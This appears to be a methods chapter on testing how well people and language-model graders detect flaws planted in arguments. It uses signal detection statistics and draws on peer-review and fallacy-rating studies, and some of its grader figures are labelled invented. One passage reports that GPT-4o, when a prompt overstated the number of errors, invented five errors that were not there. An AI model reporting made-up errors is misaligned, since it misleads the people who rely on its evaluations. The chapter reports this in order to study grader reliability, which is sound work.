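The choice task measures only whether a grader can tell the versions apart. A grader's general readiness to complain doesn't affect the result, because every grader has to pick one text. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, therefore recommend such tasks only for measuring sensitivity. But two matched texts side by side show the grader where to look, because they differ in a single passage, and graders never get that help in real grading. The tester should also vary which version comes first, in case a grader favours one position.

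Graders who do several tasks should start with the scores and finish with the choices, because each task reveals more than the one before. Park and colleagues asked people about errors first, then how far they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system, so the agreement and trust ratings came from people who had just been looking for a mistake.

### Marking explanations against the key

The person marking the graders' reports should have the answer key but not know which grader wrote which report. In the charity argument with the equivocation, the planted sentence says that most donors follow the charity closely and dozens have asked about the roof. The report "Asking about the roof shows curiosity, not that the decision affects them" is a hit. The report "'Dozens' is vague, so the charity should give a figure" is a miss, although it is about the right sentence. The tester should count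 such misses separately, because a large number would suggest that the planted sentences stand out by their style.

Disputes about a moral premise, which the tester has excluded in advance, don't count as reports in either version.

Every grader should have the same limit on how many errors it may list, perhaps three per text, because longer lists catch more flaws.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Accuracy* why a model's reason for a rejection matters. They asked five language models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which had a planted error, such as an expensive restaurant for a customer on a budget. When the models rejected a faulty recommendation, they named the requirement the restaurant failed to meet 98.1% of the time. Without that check, the rejections could have come from models that reject nearly everything, and one of the five rejected 96%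 of the correct recommendations in one condition.

A language model can do some of the marking if people check it. Chen and colleagues had two models sort the 934 reasons that the five gave for rejecting correct recommendations. Two people then labelled 103 of these without seeing the models' labels. They agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 and with the models at 0.71 to 0.76. In a planted-flaw test, a gap that large is a reason for people to mark every report that decides a hit or a miss.

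### Who reads which version

Each person should read only one version of each argument. Someone who reads both may remember the first, even with twenty other texts in between, and notice the changed sentence only because it has changed. The tester can make two booklets, one with the flawed versions of half the arguments and the clean versions of the rest, and the other with the versions swapped. Both booklets should have the same mix of flaws, difficulty levels and verdicts, and each person should get the texts in a different random order.

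An automated grader can read both versions if each one goes into a new session with any memory feature switched off.

Park and colleagues gave each person a single text, so no text could influence how a person graded another. But a tester can learn almost nothing about a person's grading from one answer. With a booklet of 40 texts, which takes about an hour to read, the tester can estimate each person's rates.

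### When flaws are rare

Half the texts in each booklet contain a planted flaw, probably a far higher share than graders meet in ordinary work. Psychologists have studied how the rarity of targets affects detection, mostly with people searching images. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more when targets are rare.

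*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changed (0.13 standard deviations, which could be due to chance). The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. The true average shift may be smaller, because small studies found the largest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data.

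None of these experiments used arguments, and for graders the effect could go the other way. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time into categories. When one category became rare and nobody told them whether they were right, they began to apply it more freely. Grading an argument resembles this sorting because graders have to decide whether a weak step is bad enough to count as a flaw. If flaws are rare, some graders may start to report minor weaknesses as flaws.

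It makes sense to plant flaws in 50% of the texts in the main test, because that share gives the most precise results for the amount of reading. To check whether graders perform differently when flaws are rare, the tester can give a separate group booklets in which only one text in ten is flawed. This takes many more readers, because 40 flawed texts then need 360 clean ones. In either condition, graders shouldn't learn their results until the end. Rarity also changes what share of a grader's flags are right, even if its hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same.

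A language model that reads each text in a new session has no information about how rare flaws are unless the prompt includes it. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of how models explain rare failures, found that whether a rarity effect appeared depended on how the models were asked.

### Warnings and wording

Telling graders how many flaws to expect can change what they report. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six language models 123 short passages containing grammatical errors. Some prompts stated a number of errors that was two too high or two too low. Raising the stated number by four, from the low number to the high one, led the GPT and Claude models to report 3.3 to 3.7 more errors, while the two Gemini models reported only 0.1 to 0.2 more. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one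 when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it reported the same one and made up five others.

Telling the models the true number of errors raised their agreement with the correct count by 0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the accuracy of their corrections by only 0.04. Yang advises testers not to reveal the expected number, and they also shouldn't tell graders that half the texts contain a flaw. Telling the models only that a passage had errors made less difference, and significantly changed the number reported by just two of the six. Asking whether there is an error is still safer, since the clean versions have none. Labels that identify a text's author can also influence graders, so the tester should leave them off.

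Asking a grader about particular kinds of flaw can make it more accurate or just make it report more flaws, whether or not they exist. Park and colleagues tested automated graders with three prompts. The graders detected 31% of omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed the kinds of error. The false-alarm rate on clean explanations was 20% with both prompts, so the list made the graders more accurate. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also raised false alarms to 50%.

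Because the wording of the prompt matters so much, the tester should write several prompts for each task, perhaps three, and report the results for each. The main result can be their average. Choosing the best prompt after seeing the results would overstate the grader's detection rate.

### Repeated runs

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Testers often set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance affects its choice of words, to zero, but this doesn't remove all the variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts flipped between runs 13.9% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 7.9% of the time at zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that the flip rate at temperature zero ranged from 0.13% for one Claude model to between 5% and 10% for another, and reached about 40% on close calls.

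A grader will probably catch a hard flaw on some runs and miss it on others. In one test, Park and colleagues ran the model five times on each explanation. It caught omissions in 28.4% of the runs, but it caught 42% of the omissions at least once. In a single run, the model would have missed some omissions that it can catch and caught others that it usually misses.

Five runs per text and prompt is a reasonable number. The tester should average the results over the runs rather than count a flaw as caught whenever at least one run catches it. If a model has a 10% chance of flagging a clean text on each run, the chance that at least one of five independent runs flags it is 41%.

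*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, notes that more runs make the average more precise but don't correct a grader that is consistently wrong.

### From counts to rates

The yes-or-no task produces four numbers for each grader, from which the tester calculates the following.

- Hit rate: H = flawed versions flagged ÷ flawed versions read
- False-alarm rate: F = clean versions flagged ÷ clean versions read
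- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The area to the left of z(p) is p, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. In Excel the function is NORMSINV.

These formulas come from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception. It assumes that every text arouses some degree of suspicion in the grader, that flawed texts arouse more on average, and that the grader flags a text when its suspicion passes a threshold. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′. If d′ is 0, the grader can't tell the versions apart. The threshold's distance from the midpoint between the averages is c, which is negative if the grader flags readily and positive if it flags reluctantly.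 Using the theory doesn't require assuming that a language model has anything like suspicion. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes its use of the theory as "functional, not literal".

Applying the formulas to the three prompts that Park and colleagues tried gives a d′ of 0.35 for the generic prompt, 1.65 for the list of errors, and 1.28 for the prompt aimed at omissions. The omissions prompt caught the most omissions, but graders were worse with it than with the list at telling flawed explanations from clean ones.

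d′ and c also help show how the verdict affected people's judgments. When the benchmark counts the verdict as wrong, people reported an error in 82% of the explanations with a planted contradiction, compared with 55% when the verdict was correct. But false alarms also rose from 4% to 27%, so d′ fell from 1.88 to 1.53 and c fell from 0.81 to −0.15. People who disliked the verdict had mostly become readier to report an error, whether or not one had been planted. If Park and colleagues divided the texts evenly, the 4% comes from about four people out of 100, so the fall in d′ may be due to chance.

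A rate of 0 or 1 is a problem because its z is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of texts for each version before dividing. Stanislaw and Todorov note that advocates of this correction recommend using it whether or not any rate is extreme, so the tester should apply it to every grader or to none. With 40 pairs, a grader that makes no mistakes gets a corrected d′ of about 4.5.

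In the explanation task, a hit requires the right reason, but any complaint about a clean version counts as a false alarm. A grader that flags every text and gives the right reason for a fifth of the flawed ones would have a hit rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. Its d′ would be far below zero, wrongly suggesting that it flags clean arguments more often than flawed ones. It is better to calculate d′ from whether the grader flagged each text at all, and to report the share of right reasons separately.

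### Two graders and 40 pairs

Suppose two automated graders each read both versions of 40 arguments, in separate sessions, and answer the yes-or-no question. These numbers are invented.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed versions flagged | 30 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Clean versions flagged | 12 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Hit rate, H | 75% | 55% |
| False-alarm rate, F | 30% | 5% |
| z(H) | 0.674 | 0.126 |
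| z(F) | −0.524 | −1.645 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.20 | 1.77 |
| Response bias, c | −0.08 | 0.76 |

B separates the versions better than A does, but it catches fewer flaws because it flags a text only when it is fairly sure. The theory predicts that if B flagged enough texts to match A's false-alarm rate of 30%, its hit rate would rise to 89%.

A test without clean versions would have ranked A first. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes such a test, with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, and acknowledges that the method doesn't measure false alarms.

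Some of A's hits are probably luck. A finds fault with 30% of clean versions, so it would presumably also find fault with 30% of the flawed versions where it missed the planted flaw. On that assumption, A caught about 26 of the planted flaws and got the other 4 hits by accident. Asking A to explain its objections would show whether that is right.

The theory also predicts that the share of correct choices on the choice task will be Φ(d′ ÷ √2), where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position on the curve back into a share. That gives 80% for A and 89% for B. If both do much better than this with matched pairs, it is probably because they can see which passage differs.

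Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, hides most of the difference between A, which is right 72.5% of the time, and B, which is right 75% of the time. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem when they attached a long account of the checks that the recommending assistant claimed to have made. The models became readier to reject, with c going from −0.94 to −1.58, and their accuracy fell from 80% to 70% even though d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68. The errors in that study were so easy to catch, however, that the comparison of d′ depends on about four misses in 285 answers. A planted-flaw test needs some hard flaws to avoid the same weakness.

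The ranking of B above A is open to question. The formula for d′ assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve for each kind of text and varies as much among flawed versions as among clean ones. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal variation particularly doubtful, and it is doubtful here too, because the set deliberately mixes easy flaws with hard ones. If suspicion varied about twice as much among flawed versions as among clean ones, the results would fit two graders that are equally good at telling the versions apart but use different thresholds.

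The tester can ask graders to rate their confidence from 1 (certain that there is no error) to 6 (certain that there is one) instead of answering yes or no. Counting every rating above a cutoff as a report of an error gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for that cutoff. Plotting these pairs for every cutoff gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve measures sensitivity without assuming that a grader's confidence varies equally for flawed and unflawed versions, an assumption that yes-or-no answers can't test. The area is 0.5 for a grader that can't tell the versions apart and 1 for a perfect one.

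### Score drops within pairs

For quality scores, the simplest measure is the mean drop within pairs.

D = (sum of [clean score − flawed score] over all pairs) ÷ number of pairs

An automated grader's score for each version should be its average over the repeated runs. Each person reads only one version, so the human score for a version is the average over everyone who read it. If D is the mean drop in score from the sound version to the flawed one, s is the standard deviation of the drops, and n is the number of pairs, the 95% interval is roughly D ± 2 × s ÷ √n. With 40 pairs, a mean drop of 0.6 points and a standard deviation of 1.5, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.1, so the grader does mark flawed versions down, but perhaps by only about 0.1 points on average.

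A score drop that isn't statistically significant is not enough to show that a grader ignores flaws, since a small test can easily miss a real drop. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* therefore adds an equivalence test, which checks whether the average change lies within a margin too small to matter. The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the scores.

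Testers can also turn scores into flags. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) splits a four-point scale into "accept" and "reject" and calculates d′ and c. The result depends on where the split falls. Unless graders have a real pass mark, it is better to calculate the share of pairs in which the clean version gets the higher score, counting ties as half. A grader that ignores the flaws will score about 50%.

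### How uncertain the rates are

A's hit rate of 75% comes from only 40 flawed versions. The Wilson interval shows how far the true rate might be from it. If p is the observed rate, n the number of texts, and k is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are:

[p + k²/2n ± k × √(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + k²/n)

For p = 0.75 and n = 40, the Wilson interval is about 60% to 86%. The simpler formula, p ± k × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly near 0 and 1. For B's false-alarm rate of 5%, it gives an impossible lower limit, with a range of −2% to 12%, while the Wilson interval is 1% to 17%. Larger samples give much narrower intervals. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), 207 major errors in 3,000 translated items give a rate of 6.9%, with a Wilson interval of 6.0% to 7.9%.

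A person who reads one booklet of 40 texts sees only 20 flawed versions, so the interval for a 75% hit rate would be 53% to 89%. That interval is too wide to rank one teacher above another.

There is a standard approximation for the uncertainty of d′, where φ is the height of the normal curve.

variance of d′ ≈ H(1 − H) ÷ [n × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) ÷ [n × φ(z(F))²]

The standard error is the square root of the variance, which is 0.30 for A and 0.39 for B. If the two graders' mistakes are unrelated, the difference between them is 0.57 ± 0.96. So these 40 pairs are consistent with B being much better than A or slightly worse.

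### Why items and graders both count

All of these intervals assume that answers are independent, which is wrong when a model reads the same text several times or several people read it. Five runs on 40 flawed versions give 200 answers about only 40 flaws. If answers about the same text have a correlation of 0.8, the 200 answers carry about as much information as 48 answers about different texts, so the Wilson interval for 200 would be far too narrow.

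The simplest protection is to treat all results for one argument as a cluster. The three flawed versions of the charity argument, for example, belong in one cluster because they share almost all their text. Chen and colleagues had 4,551 judgements but only 19 recommendation tasks, so they clustered their standard errors by task. They also repeated the analysis 19 times, leaving out a different task each time, to check that no single task produced the result. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) clusters by the 145 errors inserted into manuscripts. Another method is the bootstrap, which *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) applies to papers with inserted errors. It draws whole arguments at random, with repeats, until there are as many as in the original set, and then recalculates the result. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the result varies.

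Graders also need to be analyzed separately, partly because pooling their answers can distort d′. Suppose two graders each have a d′ of 2. One flags readily, with hits on 98% of flawed versions and false alarms on 50% of clean ones. The other is reluctant to flag, with rates of 50% and 2%. Their pooled rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.28, lower than either grader's own.

A mixed-effects model handles both problems. It is a regression that estimates average effects while allowing individual graders and arguments to differ from them. Its core is this equation.

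z(probability of a flag) = −c + d′ × x

Here x is ½ for a flawed version and −½ for a clean one, so the equation reproduces the formulas for d′ and c. The model lets c and d′ vary across graders and arguments, so its estimate of the average d′ allows for the somewhat different results that other graders, and other arguments of the same kind, would have given.

Such a model can't make up for a weak design. Park and colleagues adjusted for each situation and write that their coefficients therefore reflect contrasts within situations. That can be true for the verdict, because each situation appeared with both verdicts, but not for the planted errors, because no situation appeared both with and without an error.

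### How many pairs a comparison needs

Two graders who read the same flawed versions differ only on the flaws that one catches and the other misses. Suppose A alone catches 12 of the 40 flaws, B alone catches 4, both catch 18 and neither catches 6. If they were equally good at catching flaws, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would happen about 8% of the time, so the 20-point gap between their hit rates isn't strong evidence of a difference.

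Testers usually want an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the difference is real, where a significant result is one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. For hit rates of 75% and 55%, that takes about 90 pairs if the two graders' hits are unrelated, fewer if they tend to catch the same flaws, and about 40 if B never catches a flaw that A misses. Halving the difference to 10 points, 75% against 65%, roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed, to about 330 if the hits are unrelated.

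Detecting a difference in d′ takes even more pairs, because both rates are uncertain. Confirming that a d′ of 1.77 is higher than one of 1.20 would take about 230 pairs if the graders' mistakes are unrelated. With 120 pairs, the chance of confirming it is only about even. The 120-pair plan can show that a grader is far better than guessing, or that one grader is much better than another, but it can't rank several good graders with similar d′ values.

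The number of human graders also matters. If people's true hit rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of ten people is uncertain by about 11 points either way, however many arguments they read, and the average of forty by about 5. A tester therefore needs dozens of teachers to compare a language model with teachers in general, but to compare it with one particular teacher, the tester needs that teacher to read several booklets.

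## What tests of human graders have found

*Critical or Compliant?*, by Park and colleagues, seems to be the only published study that planted flaws in moral justifications and asked people to find them. It counted false alarms, but it had no matched pairs and accepted a bare "yes" as a detection.

The rest of the evidence about human graders comes from research on other questions. Some is from moral psychology, where researchers have varied the quality of reasons without asking anyone to find a flaw. Most is from medical journals, which have planted errors in manuscripts since the 1990s, and from an experiment with news comments.

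### Reasons that only sound good

The Defining Issues Test, first published in 1974, measures moral judgement by multiple choice and builds on Kohlberg's stages. *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) introduced a second version with five dilemmas. In one, a father considers stealing food for his starving family from a rich man who is hoarding it. People rate the importance of 12 short considerations and then rank the four most important.

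Five of the considerations in the test are meaningless, with complicated syntax and lofty wording meant to attract people who choose by sound. An invented example is "whether the horizon of duty precedes the ground of obligation". A meaningless item scores 4 points if someone ranks it first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth. The old rules disqualified the whole answer sheet if these points totaled 8 or more, so ranking such items first in two dilemmas was enough. The new rules disqualify totals above 10.

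These items resemble planted flaws, because the testers know in advance that they are worthless and have made them look good. But the testers don't ask people to find them, and someone who ranks one low may have thought it unimportant without noticing that it was nonsense. The test also doesn't pair the items with meaningful ones in equally lofty language, so it can't count false alarms. With such pairs, a tester could see whether people who avoid the nonsense recognize it or merely dislike lofty language.

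Of the 200 people in the 1999 study, 154 passed the old checks and 192 passed the new ones. The 46 who failed the old checks did not necessarily fall for the nonsense, because those checks also disqualified people for skipping too many answers, giving nearly every item the same rating, or giving rankings that contradicted their ratings. Over 25 years of use, contradictory rankings had caused most of the disqualifications.

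Rest and colleagues ran something close to a planted-flaw test on their new checks. They made fake answer sheets, some from a table of random numbers and others with the bubbles filled in to draw a Christmas tree, a pattern real test-takers had used. They then adjusted the limits by trial and error until the checks caught every fake and passed most of the real sheets. Because they used the same fakes to set the limits and to judge the checks, catching every fake is weak evidence that the checks would catch other kinds.

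Screening out graders can also distort a test's results. In Rest and colleagues' data, the old checks removed 58% of the ninth-graders (aged about 14) but only 8% of the graduate and professional students. They suspect that losing so many low scorers weakened the old test's correlation with education. In a planted-flaw test, dropping careless readers could raise the average hit rate without making anyone a better grader. Suppose 80 graders catch 60% of flaws and 20 catch 20%, for an average of 52%. If an attention check removes half of the weaker group, the average rises to about 56%. The tester should therefore report the results with and without the excluded people.

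Rest and colleagues prefer multiple choice to interviews because they doubt that people can report how they reach a moral judgement. They point out that Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like the philosopher John Rawls, while the psychologist Carol Gilligan's sounded like feminists, perhaps because people repeat what they think psychologists believe. Graders may detect bad reasoning without being able to explain it, as a three-year-old follows the rules of grammar without being able to state them. If so, asking graders to explain a flaw will undercount the flaws they notice. But a teacher who marks an essay down usually owes the student a reason, so for many graders the ability to explain is part of the job.

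Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, varied the quality of a whole argument. Participants read about an adult brother and sister who secretly sleep together once, using contraception, and then read either a strong or a weak defence of the act. The strong defence was that disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding causes birth defects, which contraception rules out here. The weak one was that the pair had added to the love in the world. Some participants had to judge the act at once, and others had to think for two minutes first. The strong defence led to more acceptance of the act than the weak one only among those who had waited.

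The study measured people's verdicts on the act, not their grades for the arguments. Someone could see that the weak argument was bad and still approve of the act, or find the strong one good and still condemn it. The study also did not ask people to find flaws, so there were no false alarms to count. The two arguments differ in far more than one step, and even the strong one has a gap, since an act can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the origins of disgust. Still, the effect of waiting matters for the design of a test. A booklet of 40 texts in an hour leaves 90 seconds to read and grade each one, and a grader that rushed may miss flaws she would catch with more time.

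### Errors planted in medical papers

Peer reviewers are experts who read a manuscript before publication and advise the editor whether to accept it. They get a long text and a general request for comments, and have to decide for themselves what to check. A teacher grading an essay is in much the same position.

In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) wrote a paper about a fictitious trial of a migraine drug, put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) inserted eight errors into a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had already accepted. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to the number of errors they found.

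Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. They took three published papers, each reporting a trial of a way to organise clinical work, changed the titles, removed the authors' names, and put nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 *BMJ* reviewers agreed to take part, and 418 to 522 of them reviewed each paper.

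| Manuscript | Serious errors planted | Found on average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine trial | 10 | about 3.4 | 34% |
| Accepted *BMJ* paper | 8 | about 2 | 25% |
| Training trial, paper 1 | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Training trial, paper 2 | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Training trial, paper 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

Reviewers found very similar shares of the planted errors across journals and texts, but these shares are averages, and individual reviewers varied widely. On the first paper of the training trial, the standard deviation in the number of errors found was 1.9, nearly as large as the mean (Houghton 2022, *Keep calm and carry on*). Reviewers did even worse on the minor errors, finding about one in five.

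Reviewers also noticed some errors more often than others. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) re-examined the training trial in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* and found that reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, an unfair method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper had noticed it, against fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of the study. The error most relevant to moral arguments is in the migraine paper, whose conclusions didn't follow from its results. This is close to a missing link, and 68% of the paper's reviewers missed it.

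None of the three experiments included a clean version of a manuscript, so none counted false alarms. We therefore can't calculate d′ from their results, or tell whether the reviewers who found the most errors were more perceptive or just wrote longer reports.

Another possible reason for the low scores is that some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough to recommend rejection, as Schroter and colleagues suggest. A reviewer who finds three fatal errors and recommends rejection has done enough to advise the editor but scores only 3 out of 9. This wouldn't affect a test with one flaw per text, because a grader who stopped after finding the flaw would have missed nothing.

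Some reviewers also found, by searching the literature, that the papers were altered copies of published articles. They either assumed the papers must be good or realised that someone had corrupted them and looked harder for errors. Schroter and colleagues thought these effects were too small to invalidate their conclusions, but they are a good reason to write new arguments for a planted-flaw test instead of altering famous ones.

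### Whether training helps

Schroter and colleagues randomly divided the reviewers into three groups before sending out the first paper. After the reviews came in, one group attended a full day of training, one got the same material as a self-taught package, and one got no training. All three groups received the second paper two or three months later and the third about six months after that. Two researchers who didn't know each reviewer's group counted how many planted errors each review identified. Their counts agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement).

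| Major errors found, out of 9 | No training | Training day | Self-taught package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, the trained reviewers found almost one more error than the others. The gap was smaller on the third paper and was no longer significant once the analysis adjusted for the first reviews. Houghton writes that the trial found no significant improvement from training, but this overlooks the difference on the second paper.

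It is not clear what the reviewers learned. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of those who attended the training day recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. Every paper was full of errors, so rejection was always the right answer. The higher rejection rates could mean that training made reviewers better at telling good papers from bad ones, or just more willing to criticise. The trial could have distinguished these effects by including a clean version of each paper, since only greater willingness to criticise would have led reviewers to reject more good papers.

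Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued. Their departure probably raised the later averages. The strict checks on the Defining Issues Test similarly removed the weakest test-takers.

Other trials give little reason to expect more from short courses. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, pooled five comparisons with 616 reviewers and found that training, mentoring and feedback had no effect on the quality of their reports. Results varied a lot between trials, and all four trials were at high risk of bias because people dropped out. Report quality also doesn't measure how many errors a reviewer finds, since editors can rate a review highly for being thorough and constructive even if it misses the main problem.

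Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017), in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, used planted errors for teaching. They recruited 78 neurology residents (doctors in specialist training) and asked them to review five manuscripts over a year. Each manuscript had ten deliberate errors, mostly breaches of the published guidelines for reporting medical research. They assigned half the residents a mentor to discuss their reviews with.

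Wong and colleagues compared residents' scores on a statistics test before and after the year, and the quality of their first and last reviews. The published results don't include how many planted errors the residents found or how many false alarms they raised. Test scores fell in both groups, by 8.5 points with a mentor and 13.9 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The quality of the reviews didn't differ significantly either. Yet residents with a mentor agreed much more strongly that the programme had improved their understanding of research methods (3.69 against 2.61 on a five-point scale). Of the *BMJ* reviewers who answered after the training day, 81% expected to write better reviews. Graders' own reports that a course has made them better at spotting bad arguments are therefore weak evidence that it has.

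Wong and colleagues also lost many volunteers as the study went on. Of the 78 residents, 64 reviewed the first manuscript, 35 the third and only 21 all five. Most of those who explained why they hadn't finished a review said they were too busy. A test that asks each teacher to read several booklets may lose many of its teachers.

### The same errors with a different conclusion

One peer-review experiment did use matched texts, though both versions were faulty. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a note from the European Association of Science Editors, summarises the experiment, which was run by Emerson and colleagues. Two orthopaedic journals sent 210 reviewers a report of a medical trial. The treatment worked in one version and made no difference in the other, but the reports were otherwise the same.

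Two versions of a paper had identical methods and the same errors, but reviewers found more errors in the version where the treatment made no difference. They also gave that version's methods lower marks than the positive version's, and were less likely to recommend publishing it.

The trial had no error-free version, so we can't tell whether the disappointing result made reviewers better at spotting errors or more inclined to find fault in general. For moral verdicts, Park and colleagues' results suggest it is mostly general fault-finding, since people who read a verdict they probably disliked also reported more errors in the clean explanations. Either way, the effect on hit rates is the same, which is the reason for planting every kind of flaw in arguments for both verdicts.

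### Who the readers think wrote it

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how people and language models judge the same bad arguments. In the study, 505 American adults each read 32 news comments. Half the comments contained a fallacy, two of each of eight kinds, including slippery slopes, false dilemmas and hasty generalisations. One comment argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people there should stick to the tradition. Participants rated how logically accurate the reasoning was, from 1 to 5, and how confident they were in that rating.

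The groups differed only in what they were told about the author. The instructions attributed all the comments to a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance, and one group got no information. People had actually written all of them with AI assistance. Nahar and colleagues also gave the same comments and labels to three language models, each of which rated every comment three times. The table shows the average ratings.

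| Grader | Comments | No label | Human | AI | Human with AI | AI with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Clean | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 | 3.86 | 3.88 |
| People | Fallacious | 2.40 | 3.35 | 2.53 | 3.37 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | Clean | 3.52 | 3.50 | 3.23 | 3.38 | 3.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fallacious | 2.72 | 2.83 | 2.58 | 2.66 | 2.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Clean | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.46 | 3.65 | 3.52 |
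| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fallacious | 2.33 | 2.41 | 2.29 | 2.43 | 2.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Clean | 2.94 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 2.88 | 2.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fallacious | 2.20 | 2.22 | 2.18 | 2.20 | 2.16 |

When the comments had no authorship label, people rated the fallacious ones 1.47 points below the clean ones. The gap shrank to 0.42 when people believed a human had written everything. The label "Human with AI" had nearly the same effect, apparently because people took it to mean human ideas that an AI had polished. They took "AI with human" to mean AI ideas that a human had polished, and the gap in that group was 1.29.

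Nahar and colleagues asked for ratings rather than reports of errors, so their study has no false-alarm rate, but the ratings of clean comments can partly substitute for one. If a human byline only made people more generous, they should have rated the clean comments higher too, and the scale left room for that. Those ratings hardly changed. People seem to have become worse at telling flawed comments from clean ones, perhaps partly because they read less carefully. The two groups with the reassuring labels spent about 25 minutes on the comments, while the others spent about 28.

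The labels made no significant difference to how any of the models rated the fallacious comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fallacious comments lowest of any grader, but it also rated the clean ones lowest, so its low ratings alone are not evidence that it noticed the flaws. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the widest gap of the three models between its ratings of clean and fallacious comments.

Nahar and colleagues report that the models judged fallacies more strictly than people did, and they attribute most of this difference to the two groups with the reassuring labels. Without a label, people had a wider gap in average ratings than any of the models. This doesn't prove that people were better at detecting fallacies, because the gap also depends on how much of the scale a grader uses and how much its ratings vary. But the choice of label can determine whether people or models appear better.

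Average confidence was a poor guide to how well graders did. People averaged 3.86 for fallacious comments and 3.90 for clean ones, and their confidence was about the same under every label, including the two that misled them. The models were more confident than people, averaging about 4.0 to 4.7. These averages can't show whether individual people were more confident when they were right, but they do show that a group of graders can be confident without grading well.

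People and models also misjudged different fallacies. People were most lenient towards hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, while the models were strict about false dilemmas and most lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition. If the same held for moral arguments, a person and a model working together might catch more flaws than either would alone. But part of the difference may come from the answer key, because several of the eight kinds of fallacy are sometimes good arguments. One of the study's own examples of a fallacy is the argument that evolution is true because Richard Dawkins, an expert on it, says so. Someone who rates that reasoning "somewhat logically accurate" has a fair case. Nahar and colleagues note that even expert annotators often disagreed about which comments in this collection were fallacious.

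The study also didn't use matched pairs. Each news article appeared with a fallacious comment for some readers and a clean one for others, but these were separate comments rather than copies that differed in one passage, so some of the gap in their ratings may come from differences in style or topic. The effect of the labels doesn't have this problem, since every group rated the same comments. The team also avoided politically or emotionally charged subjects, whereas readers of moral arguments often care a great deal about the conclusion.

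### People with a model's help

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a language model to write critiques of summaries, then had people look for flaws in summaries with or without those critiques. Some of the summaries were written by humans to be deliberately misleading. People found about 50% more flaws when they had the critiques. The main result was a count of flaws found, without a matching rate of false alarms, so people with critiques may also have made more groundless complaints.

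That model is now several generations old, and later work at OpenAI also counted reports of bugs that weren't there. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert bugs into computer code and describe each one, creating an answer key. Teams of a person and a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that weren't there.

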